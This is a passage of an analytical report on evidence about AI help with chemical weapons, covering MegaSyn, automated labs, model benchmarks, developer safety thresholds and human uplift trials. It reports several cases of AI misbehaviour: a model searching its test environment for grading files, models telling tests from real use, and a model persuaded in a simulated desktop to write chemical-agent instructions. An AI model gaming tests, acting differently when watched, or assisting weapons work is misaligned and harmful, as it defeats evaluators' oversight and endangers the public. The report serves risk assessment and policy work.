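The paper drew official attention within months. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the researchers briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Lentzos hoped the work would be a "springboard for policy development". Ekins dates the White House contact to March 2022, the month of publication. In June he spoke in Paris to the Australia Group, whose member governments coordinate export controls on materials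 for chemical and biological weapons. He was also invited that month to an OPCW workshop in The Hague on AI in chemistry. The FBI telephoned him, and in August he had an invitation from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the part of the Pentagon that later paid for Bajema and Zarka's study.

Companies and government bodies also approached Ekins with proposals for collaboration and business. The warning was therefore good publicity for his firm, but that is no reason to doubt the result, since the journal's reviewers could examine the method. That July, the four researchers published a one-page follow-up, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). In 2023 they published ten recommendations, including ethics training for computing students and controlled access to generative models.

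Descriptions of the result grew stronger as it spread, starting with the paper itself. The authors call their work a "computational proof of concept for making biochemical weapons", although they made nothing. On 18 March 2022, Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) said that such algorithms can "easily be inverted to develop bioweapons", which also gets the type of weapon wrong. By August, Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, were introducing a podcast with the claim that the model could design thousands of new biochemical weapons at least as toxic as VX, omitting the word "predicted" and calling the candidate molecules weapons.

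The OPCW working group's report of 2026 is more careful. It says that the model generated tens of thousands of molecules "predicted to have very high toxicity", including structures "related to" known chemical warfare agents. The second phrase is weaker than the paper's claim that the program's output included known agents themselves. But the passage does not mention that nobody made the molecules, so a reader unfamiliar with the field could take "generate" to mean that a laboratory produced them.

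The group also says the findings illustrate that such models can, in some configurations, reduce the expertise needed to identify possible targets for synthesis. Its only evidence for this, as for its remarks about untrained users, is an experiment that specialists ran. The paper's best support for the idea that access is wider is a remark that MegaSyn's underlying software resembles readily available open-source programs, but someone could download such a program without being able to adapt it or judge what it produces.

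The working group then discusses possible safeguards. Vendors of chemistry software could verify their users' identities, screen requests for prohibited chemicals, and test models for dangerous abilities before release. The proposal for such tests comes mainly from an analysis of biological design tools. The idea of testing before release also applies to chemistry, but chemistry models would need a different list of abilities to test.

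### Laboratories that run experiments

Automated laboratories could in principle do part of the work of turning a predicted molecule into a real one. By 2025 some AI systems had begun to do this in ordinary research. Alampara and colleagues describe ChemCrow, a language model connected to specialised chemistry tools, which planned and carried out the synthesis of new compounds. Another model, Chemma, learned from 1.28 million questions and answers about chemical reactions. Its developers used it to find good conditions for a previously unreported reaction in only 15 experimental runs.

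These results are stronger evidence than a list of structures because the reactions were carried out. They show that AI can direct some laboratory work when chemists have set up suitable equipment and the task resembles well-documented reactions. ChemCrow relies on high-quality data about past reactions, which could limit it in unfamiliar areas of chemistry. Neither result involved chemical weapons, and neither shows whether an automated system could make a highly toxic substance safely or make enough of it to matter.

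Such laboratories are becoming easier to use. The OPCW working group describes cloud laboratories as operating around the clock and selling access by subscription, by agreement with institutions or by the experiment. Self-driving laboratories are moving from custom-built research systems to more standard, modular ones, and some designs would let remote users run experiments with little practical experience. The group also reports that cost, intellectual property and safety make it hard to predict how self-driving laboratories will develop in the long term. Public information on the number and types of cloud laboratories is limited, so RAND's count of 15 organisations is a rough guide to how widespread they are.

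The working group makes a stronger claim about access in its recommendation than in its findings. It first finds that self-driving laboratories "may" lower operational barriers for people who do not run a traditional laboratory. In the recommendation that follows, it writes that commercial platforms, modular equipment and AI tools "are lowering operational barriers". The stronger claim may well be right for legitimate researchers, who can open an account and order an experiment, but that does not show that the barriers have fallen for someone whose order would alarm the provider.

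Some of the literature behind the concern is about biology. The OPCW group draws on a paper by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that treats cloud laboratories as new actors in biotechnology. The paper's point about export controls also applies to chemistry. A customer in one country can send digital instructions to robots in another, so officials who watch only shipments of materials may miss part of the activity. The group also cites work on synthetic biology, the engineering of living systems, which suggests that automation may "deskill" complex tasks. This applies less well to chemistry, because it depends on what the robots can do, and chemistry is harder for them in some respects.

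The specialists consulted by Bajema and Zarka judged that automated chemical synthesis lags behind automation in biology because chemical reactions can require complex conditions and safety rules keep people involved. A robot that moves small amounts of liquid between trays can do a useful share of routine biological work, but a single chemical synthesis may need several kinds of equipment and different conditions at each step. Respondents to the study's survey also thought it an overstatement to say that AI could automate "most stages" of chemical weapons production, though they considered AI valuable for controlling reactors and improving processes.

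That judgement deserves some weight, but it comes from a small group and is a year old. Between 17 and 34 people answered each core question about chemical weapons, compared with 29 to 53 for biological ones, and most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. Bajema and Zarka expect the need for human skill to shrink as AI becomes better integrated with robotics. Chemical automation can also trail biological automation and still advance quickly. A better measure would be a regular public test, using harmless compounds, of which kinds of reaction automated laboratories can complete without human help. The periodic technical assessments and practical exercises that the OPCW group recommended could provide one.

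## Capability: what tests of AI models show about chemical weapons

The 2022 experiment did not involve a chatbot. AI companies test the models behind their chatbots before releasing them. These tests measure capability, which is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for harm. Published results from two developers, Anthropic and Reflection AI, contain far more evidence about biology than about chemistry.

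### Capability, willingness and harm

A model's capability is separate from its willingness, which is how readily it complies with a harmful request. A model may refuse a request it could answer correctly, or comply and get the answer wrong. Neither capability nor willingness amounts to harm, which also requires a person to ask, act on the answer and complete the remaining stages of an attack.

Developers try to measure capability without refusals getting in the way. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic ran its automated tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on several versions of the model, including "helpful-only" versions without the training that teaches a model to refuse, and reported the highest score any version achieved. This is a sensible way to estimate the most a model could do, but an ordinary user may get much less help from the finished product.

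Tests of willingness count how often the finished model refuses requests. One such test, BioTIER, has 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The company's own model, Beam, refused 64.6 per cent of the high-risk requests, while ten of the others each refused fewer than 36 per cent. Beam's frequent refusals did not mean that it knew little, since it also came first, by a narrow margin, on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens.

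A refusal rate can also hide how serious the failures are. In an example from Anthropic, a model that gives detailed guidance on chemical weapons a quarter of the time might get about the same average score for cooperating with misuse as a model that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party.

Companies that run their own models can add classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. A company that has published a model's weights cannot control how other people run it. Capability therefore matters more for open-weight models, and a model's refusal to help is less reassuring.

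### How the tests work

The simplest tests are multiple choice. The chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, has 408 questions with four possible answers each. According to Reflection AI, the questions range from general chemistry to making, obtaining and deploying chemicals. Specialists wrote them, and at least two experts from different organisations checked them. The questions leave out information too sensitive to publish and instead cover knowledge that someone would need first or that is closely related.

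A multiple-choice test is cheap, and anyone can repeat it. With four answers to choose from, a model that guesses every time will still score about 25 per cent. Someone planning an attack does not have a list of possible answers, and recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one. The format also doesn't test whether a model can combine facts into a workable plan or identify why an experiment failed.

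Some biology tests are much harder to pass by guessing. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Each question has between four and ten statements, and a model earns credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. These questions come closer to testing tacit knowledge than a textbook quiz does. But they are about viruses, so a good score is weak evidence that a model could troubleshoot a chemical reaction.

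Other tests require written answers, which graders score against an expert's marking scheme. World-Class Biology has 96 questions about research problems, with expert-written notes on what a good answer must contain and which errors it must avoid. Reflection AI had three AI models apply the scheme and took the majority verdict. Written answers test reasoning better than multiple choice does, but graders still judge only the text, and a protocol that reads well can fail in the laboratory. AI graders may also make the same mistakes as the model they are grading.

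In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length, much as an attacker might, and judge how useful its answers would be to one. Anthropic's biology red-teamers found Opus 4.6 good at summarising literature and suggesting ideas, but not consistently useful on new problems. They also found that it presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence. The findings about usefulness are specific to biology, but the one about confidence probably applies to chemistry too, because a model's confident tone does not depend on the subject.

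Red-teaming can uncover problems that no one thought to put in a benchmark, but its results depend on who the experts are and how long they spend. An expert will notice errors that a beginner would act on, so red-teaming doesn't directly show what a beginner would achieve. Some developers therefore also run trials with human participants.

### The evidence on Beam

Beam scored 62.4 per cent on the WMDP chemistry questions. The models in Reflection AI's comparison ranged from 58.6 to 78.2 per cent, with GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 at the top. If each model answered some questions reliably and guessed at random on the rest, Beam would have answered about half without guessing, and the top model about 71 per cent. With 408 questions, each score has a statistical margin of four or five points either way. The top three models are within 1.2 points of each other, so their scores are statistically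 indistinguishable, but their lead over Beam is too large to be chance.

The company's biological evidence is much fuller.

| Type of evidence | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Four sets, 503 questions | One set, 408 questions |
| Comparison with human experts | All four sets | None |
| Tasks of many steps using software | Two | None |
| Refusal test for the field | 542 requests | None; general refusal tests only |
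| Trial with human participants | 20 people | None |

The chemistry score of 62.4 per cent is hard to interpret because there is no score from human experts to compare it with. The only comparisons are with other models and with guessing, so the score could be better or worse than a working chemist's. On the text-only virology questions, by contrast, Beam scored 52 per cent and human experts scored 21.1 per cent.

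The scoring method adds to the difficulty. The models could reason at length before answering the biology questions. On the chemistry questions, the software only checked which of the letters A to D the model rated most probable, without letting it write anything. That may understate what Beam could do for a user who let it reason first. But the chemistry questions are public, and if any were in a model's training data, its score would overstate its knowledge of the subject.

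Reflection AI acknowledges that higher accuracy on the test "does not, by itself, demonstrate operational chemical-weapons capability". But its conclusion that Beam's chemical knowledge "remains at the level of general, publicly available science" goes further than this evidence. A benchmark that leaves out sensitive information cannot show whether a model's knowledge stops there. The company also cites an outside evaluation in support, but gives no figures from it in its chemistry section.

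Reflection AI rates the chemical risk from Beam as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially add to the threat compared with similar open-weight models. The benchmark supports this judgement about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already possible, reasonably well because several available models scored higher. But the rating doesn't establish that open-weight models as a group are safe, because if the existing ones were already dangerous, an equally dangerous new model could still receive the same rating.

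Even the biology results do not show what would happen in a laboratory. In one task, Beam used software tools to design DNA fragments, and 23 of its 28 completed attempts passed automatic checks. Reflection AI warns that a pass does not mean that a supplier would accept the order or that the fragments would work. A chemical equivalent would have the same weakness, but unlike the WMDP questions, it would at least test whether a model can complete a task with several steps.

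### Why scores can mislead in both directions

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that it has become harder to test models reliably before release. Models more often distinguish tests from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests. As a result, dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

The UK AI Security Institute measured this kind of awareness in Opus 4.6 while testing whether the model would sabotage safety research. According to Anthropic, the institute showed the model pairs of conversations and asked which of the two was the test. Opus 4.6 chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. The task did not involve chemistry, but a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave more cautiously during tests, so a test of its willingness to help with chemical weapons could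 understate the risk.

Loopholes in a test tend to inflate scores. During the DNA design task, Beam searched its computer environment for files that might contain the grading rules or the expected answers, but found none that helped. If it had found the answers, it would have earned a high score without showing any skill in design.

Because AI capabilities are uneven, it is also risky to extrapolate from one field to another. Bengio and colleagues call these capabilities "jagged" because leading systems succeed at some difficult tasks and fail at others that look simple. A high score in virology is therefore a reason to test a model on chemistry, but it can't replace that test. A better chemical assessment would include unpublished troubleshooting questions, working chemists' scores for comparison, and multi-step tasks that use harmless compounds.

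Some of this work may already exist but be unpublished. Anthropic relies on partners for its chemical assessments, and it gives more detail about its arrangements for nuclear risk. There, a US government agency tests Anthropic's models and shares only general findings with the company, which does not publish the results. Similar secrecy would be reasonable for parts of chemistry. The published chemical evidence is thin, but outsiders can't be sure how much testing has taken place.

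### What developers decided, and on what evidence

Developers use test results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Under the policy that applied to Opus 4.6, a model reached Anthropic's threshold for its third safety level, ASL-3, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create, obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's own tests concentrated on one of these four kinds of weapon.

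Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (Anthropic, 2025) calls this a precaution, taken because improved test results meant the company could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific backgrounds develop such weapons. The post adds that the tests and safeguards at first focused mainly on biological weapons.

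A published summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 lists tests of virology, DNA screening, computational biology and planning to acquire biological weapons, but none of chemistry. Anthropic therefore restricted chemical assistance mainly because of results in biology. Those results did not measure the model's ability in chemistry, but the restrictions may still have been prudent, since a model that has improved in one science has often improved in others.

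Nine months later, Anthropic stated explicitly for Opus 4.6 that it does not "currently run specific evaluations on chemical risks internally" and that it prioritizes biology. It does monitor use of the model for chemical risks. Opus 4.6 met or crossed the company's thresholds on all but one of the ASL-3 tests, and Anthropic released it with the same level of safeguards as Opus 4.

Anthropic's more recent documents group chemical and biological weapons together and use two levels, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. In June 2026, its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 treated both models as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, though the judgment on CB-2 was less clear than for earlier models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published the following month, reached the same conclusions about that model, which Anthropic considers no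 more capable overall than Fable 5.

In the June document, Anthropic went beyond expressing doubt and judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic thought Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who otherwise lacked the ability to make such weapons, but it acknowledged uncertainty.

A joint label for chemical and biological weapons does not show how much evidence there is for each. One automated test for CB-2, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, requires a model to design RNA sequences. This biology task has little bearing on whether the model could help anyone devise a new poison. Readers who see "CB-1" need to know which of the tests behind it were chemical.

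### "We cannot rule it out"

Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 depended on a type of test it calls a rule-out evaluation. The company concludes that a model lacks a dangerous ability if it falls short of a threshold that any dangerous model should reach. A model that reaches the threshold isn't necessarily dangerous, but the test can't rule out the ability. To show that a model is dangerous, Anthropic uses more demanding rule-in evaluations, and even then its executives make the final decision based on all the evidence.

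Passing a test may reveal little about whether a model is dangerous. For example, suppose that one new model in ten has a dangerous ability, and that all of these models pass the test, as do half of the others. A model that fails does not have the ability. For a model that passes, the chance that it has the ability rises from 10 to about 18 per cent. If models then improve at ordinary science until 95 per cent of those without the dangerous ability also pass, a pass raises that chance only from 10 to about 10.5 per cent.

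If nobody runs a test, the chance stays at 10 per cent. A developer could truthfully say "we cannot rule it out" in all of these cases except the one where the model fell short. The phrase is equally true of a model that has done alarmingly well in chemistry and one whose chemistry nobody has tested. A developer that treats a threshold as crossed on this basis may therefore lack evidence that the model is safe without having found that it is dangerous.

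Automated tests become less useful as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic considered its automated biology tests for the next safety level, ASL-4, largely saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to help show that a model was below that level. The company still judged Opus 4.6 to be below ASL-4, based on expert red-teaming and trials with people. A developer can therefore still reach a conclusion when its automated tests are saturated, provided it has better evidence. Anthropic has published no comparable evidence for chemistry.

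Developers have good reasons for placing the burden of proof on those who claim a model is safe. Anthropic describes the biological danger as unlikely but extremely serious, and wrongly clearing a model could do far more harm than restricting it unnecessarily. The company also argues that a chatbot differs from a website because it can sort good information from bad and help when something goes wrong. A developer is well placed to meet the burden of proof because it controls the model, earns money from it and can pay for the tests. Nordmann's complaint that sceptics must disprove a speculative technology is weaker here because the model exists and its developer can examine it.

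Only some of these reasons apply to chemistry. A chatbot's ability to answer follow-up questions could help both a poisoner and someone working with a virus. But Anthropic prioritizes biology because a virus can spread far beyond its first victims, and because DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have become cheaper and easier to obtain. Neither reason applies to an ordinary chemical agent. These differences justify testing biology first, and they make the case for acting on suspicion alone weaker for chemistry than for a potential pandemic.

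The recent chemical attacks that Blum stresses are a reason to test AI models more for chemical risks. Developers that rank dangers by their worst possible outcome will focus on biology, but they would spend more on chemistry if they ranked dangers by how often people have attempted attacks.

The wording also tends to lose its qualifications when others repeat it. In their list of recent developments, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. They present this as a concern about biological weapons. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) attributes a similar finding to an unnamed industry safety report and refers to "chemical or biological" weapons. That phrase fairly describes what policies such as Anthropic's cover,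 but a reader could easily conclude that the companies had tested their models on chemistry and found the results worrying.

*Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on a yes-or-no threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can express degrees of concern, but it also gives the company more discretion, so outsiders need to see the evidence for each kind of weapon separately to check the conclusion.

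Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities change quickly while evidence about risks arrives slowly, so governments may either lock in measures that do not work or leave people exposed while they wait. With money and effort, more chemical testing could reduce part of this dilemma fairly quickly, because developers already have the models and there are chemists who could help test them.

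### How a finding about willingness became one about capability

In February 2026, newspapers and websites reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had assisted with chemical weapons. The reports were based on Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which examines whether the model might act against its users or its developer on its own initiative. The document excludes risks that come mainly from people deliberately misusing the model, but it repeats a finding about misuse from the model's system card. In new tests, both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had shown "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" when operating a computer through its graphical interface. This included knowingly supporting, "in small ways", efforts towards chemical weapons and other serious crimes.

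The system card describes the tests behind that sentence. Anthropic gave the Claude models a simulated desktop computer with ordinary office programs and had a second AI system play the user. In one case the simulated user persuaded Opus 4.6 to write detailed instructions for making a known chemical warfare agent. That seems more serious than "in small ways" suggests. But the tests were a small pilot outside the main scored set, and Anthropic does not report how often such failures occurred.

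Anthropic concluded that its usual safety training probably worked less well in this setting than in plain conversation. This result is about willingness, because the model did something it should have refused to do. Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same tests, so the problem wasn't new with Opus 4.6.

Press accounts varied in how much of this they included. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) correctly presented the finding as a vulnerability to misuse and quoted the words "in small ways". It then said that the assessment looked at actions taken largely by the models themselves, without malicious human input. That is true of the sabotage assessment as a whole, but next to the chemical finding it could lead readers to think that the model had started work on a weapon unprompted, when a simulated user had asked for help.

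The headline of SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) was further from the finding, although the article kept the qualification. No weapon was being developed, because the user and the computer were both part of a simulation. NDTV's summary line left out the testing context and said that the AI "assisted in chemical weapon development". NDTV also linked the behaviour to the model being pushed to optimise its goals, a detail from a different test about manipulating other participants.

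Upstox added to the confusion by introducing the findings with the claim that the model had "demonstrated capabilities" not seen in the developer's earlier systems. Its first example was the chemical result, but the pilot had not measured how much chemistry the model knew, and the earlier model had done much the same thing.

The failure still matters because a developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability depends more heavily on the model's refusals and on any classifiers around it, so a setting in which refusals weaken needs fixing. Showing capability would have required a chemist to check whether the instructions were correct, and a comparison with what the same user could find without the model. Anthropic's account of the pilot mentions neither step.

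## Uplift: how much difference AI makes to a person's results

Uplift is how much better a person's results are with AI than they would have been without it. A chatbot's answer can be correct and still provide no uplift, because the person might have found the same information with a search engine. Researchers usually assign people at random to work with or without AI and compare the two groups, because if the same person did the task both ways, the first attempt would affect the second.

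### What to compare with what

The simplest measure of uplift is a difference between two success rates:

U = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Researchers also report uplift as a ratio, the success rate with the tool divided by the rate without it, which can give a very different impression from the difference between the two rates. A tool that raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 multiplies it by four but adds only 0.3 percentage points, while one that raises it from 40 to 60 per cent adds 20 points but multiplies it by only 1.5. If 1,000 people made the attempt, the first tool would produce three extra successes and the second 200. A large ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the starting rate.

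The comparison group must have internet access, since a real attacker would. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence on biological weapons, points out that the classroom exercise with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had no such group, so nobody knows what similar students would have found by searching the web without AI.

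Marginal risk extends the comparison to every tool people can already get, including other AI models. Reflection AI ran a small trial of this kind, in which ten people used Beam for a biology planning task and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. The Beam users averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 users 6.6. But most participants scored zero, so a few people's scores determined the averages, and the difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. The trial found no sign that Beam is the more dangerous of the two, but the task was too hard for most participants to reveal much about either model. With only those two groups, the trial also could not measure how much either model helps beyond what people can do with the internet alone.

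Comparing each model only with its latest rival can also hide gradual change. If each of 20 successive models raised its users' success rate by 10% relative to the model before, none would look much more dangerous than its predecessor, but the last would bring the rate to almost seven times the original. Developers could track the total increase by including an internet-only group in every trial.

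### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with physical work comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers told them the goal of each task but not how to achieve it. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

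The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, so the groups differed in their access to AI but not in their preparation. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success as completing all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). U was −1.4 percentage points, and the ratio was 0.79. One more or one fewer success in either group would have changed these figures noticeably, so they are not evidence that AI made people worse.

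The AI group did better on some parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of them succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, although it did not help more of them finish.

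Judging by the chat logs, this may be because participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend materials, which the models often got wrong. AI users requested their first materials sooner than the internet group but asked for the correct ones about equally often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users came to think that the models had helped them less, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped and ended up with the higher opinion of it.

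### What an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 allows

The trial had too few successes to give a clear answer. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. Only nine people succeeded. Three more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio of its success rate to the internet group's from 0.79 to about 1.4. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

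Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get more out of the data. They did this after seeing how few people had finished, so the result is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62.

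The range includes both no effect and a large one. If 10 per cent of people succeed at a task without AI, the rate with AI could be as low as 7.4 per cent, which would mean that AI gets in the way, or as high as 26.2 per cent, which would be a serious change. These values are not all equally likely, and the model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at least a little. Quoting the trial as proof that chatbots give no uplift therefore misuses it, as does quoting the 1.4 without its interval.

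The interval is evidence against claims of much larger effects. If mid-2025 models had made novices ten times as likely to succeed at such tasks, a result like this would have been very improbable. A modest gain at each task also did not visibly compound. Multiplying the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three successive tasks would nearly triple the chance of completing them all, but the estimated multiplier for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

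A bigger trial could narrow the range. By the standard formula, if 6.6 per cent of people succeed without AI, researchers need roughly 250 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

### Written plans and computer tasks

Earlier trials asked people to write plans instead of doing laboratory work. The two best known, both from 2024, also concerned biology. RAND divided 45 people into 15 teams, gave each team either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023, and had experts score their plans for a biological attack. The plans made with AI did not score significantly higher. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people, half with doctorates in biology and half students, and found at most mild uplift, which was not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes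 tested. This correction matters because a researcher who tests many outcomes will probably find an apparent effect in one of them by chance.

Peppin and colleagues concluded, largely from these two studies, that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet. They also reviewed a test of Claude 3, for which Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" without fully describing the method. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the field of model evaluation as methodologically immature because developers are often unclear about how they ran their tests.

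Peppin and colleagues were right that the evidence did not support the more confident public warnings, and that information is only one part of an attack. But their conclusion about risk is firmer than the studies justify. A trial with 15 teams can easily miss a real effect, so a non-significant result is not evidence that the effect is close to zero. They acknowledge the small samples and note that the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had worked on three of the four studies they compared. Peppin and several of the co-authors work for Cohere, a company that develops language models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them. An earlier version of the review dates from December 2024, before all the larger trials.

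Later results conflict with the review's view that AI adds little to a person's access to information. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between using AI and using only the internet, while 47 people with technical backgrounds worked under one condition or the other. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had scores from experts using only the internet for four of the problem sets, and novices with AI beat those scores on three.

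The figure may be inflated because participants knew which condition they were in, some had tested language models before, and a few found questions from two of the public problem sets online. These factors seem unlikely to account for a fourfold difference. More importantly, the AI models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them. Much of the uplift may therefore have come from novices passing on a model's answers, which they could not do in laboratory work.

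Zhang's estimate is far higher than Hong's, and the two intervals do not quite overlap. The most likely explanation is the difference in tasks, because AI helped much more with answering questions than with carrying out procedures. The age of the models cannot explain the gap, since both groups of novices could use o3, Claude Opus 4 and versions of Gemini 2.5. A small pilot is consistent with this pattern but is weak evidence for it. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), ten people attempted a three-day laboratory procedure, half of them with ChatGPT as well as the internet, and one more person finished in the ChatGPT group.

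In 2025 Anthropic tested how well people could plan to acquire biological weapons, with eight to ten people in each group. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, this contributed to the decision to release Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. A ratio of 2.53 lies just inside Hong's interval, so the laboratory trial cannot rule out an effect as large as the one reported for Opus 4, although a score for a plan is not the same as success in the laboratory.

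### Trials that included chemistry

At least two developers have published trials in which people wrote plans for chemical attacks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of models long since surpassed by newer ones, describes six-hour exercises in which pairs of people wrote fictional plans for a chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had no formal training, and others had some scientific or operational experience. After experts judged the plans, Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of increasing the danger.

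Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger trial on an unreleased model. About 530 people took part in its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear sections, 137 of them in the chemical section. These 137 had taken at least one college-level chemistry course but had no degree in the subject, so the results do not cover complete beginners or trained chemists. They all worked from the same fictional scenario. One group of 45 used the model from the start, and a group of 47 had only the internet. Another 45 spent the first day planning with the internet and revised their plans with the model on the second. Chemists and specialists in terrorism scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

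Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard for what they call material uplift. On at least one measure, the model had to improve both new and revised plans by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale. The model did not meet this standard in chemistry. It provided no technical uplift, though revising plans with it improved their operational side by close to the threshold amount.

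| Field | Material uplift | Assisted work with expert-level instruction from the model | Experts' estimate that an assisted plan would achieve delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% |

The chemical and radiological rows show why capability and uplift need to be measured separately. The model gave expert-level instruction about equally often in both fields, but it improved people's plans enough to meet the standard only in the radiological one. The chemistry participants may already have been able to find what they needed for a plan of that quality on the internet.

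This is the most direct evidence on chemical uplift among the trials described here, but it could understate or overstate the effect. A model that greatly helped people starting from scratch, but not people revising their plans, would still be rated as giving "no material uplift". The group that revised its plans had four extra hours as well as the model, and nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the apparent operational gain may have come from the extra time.

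The experts' percentages are also poor estimates of what would happen. The chemists put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 11 per cent, and the average chance of at least 100 casualties also at 11 per cent, which implies that nearly every attack that reached its target would cause mass casualties. In the historical database that Gupta and colleagues use, only 11 of 214 chemical attacks did so. Comparisons between groups can still be valid despite this kind of error, because the same experts scored all the plans.

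Neither trial involved making anything. Gupta and colleagues compiled a table of human trials, though it omits Meta's. Every study in the table that took place in a physical laboratory is about biology. Companies and governments may have run laboratory studies of chemistry without publishing them.

### From biology in 2025 to chemistry in late 2026

Hong's trial measured skills such as keeping cells alive and free of contamination. Chemists need different skills, such as controlling a reaction and purifying the product. AI might help a novice chemist more than a novice biologist, because chemical procedures are sometimes simpler to describe. Or it might help less, because a mistake can injure the chemist. We can't tell which from the biology results. In Gupta's results, the same model gave material uplift in one field but not in the other three, so findings from one field may not hold in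 another.

Safe stand-in tasks limit what any such trial can show. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, so their trial did not test whether AI helps people obtain either. They also set the tasks separately, so nobody had to combine them into one project. A chemical version would need harmless compounds, which would remove one of the main difficulties of making a poison, the risk of being killed while making it. Success rates would then be too high in both groups, and the measured uplift could be too high or too low. A harmless task might also leave out the tacit knowledge that matters most for weapons, although specialists disagree about how much of it a novice needs.

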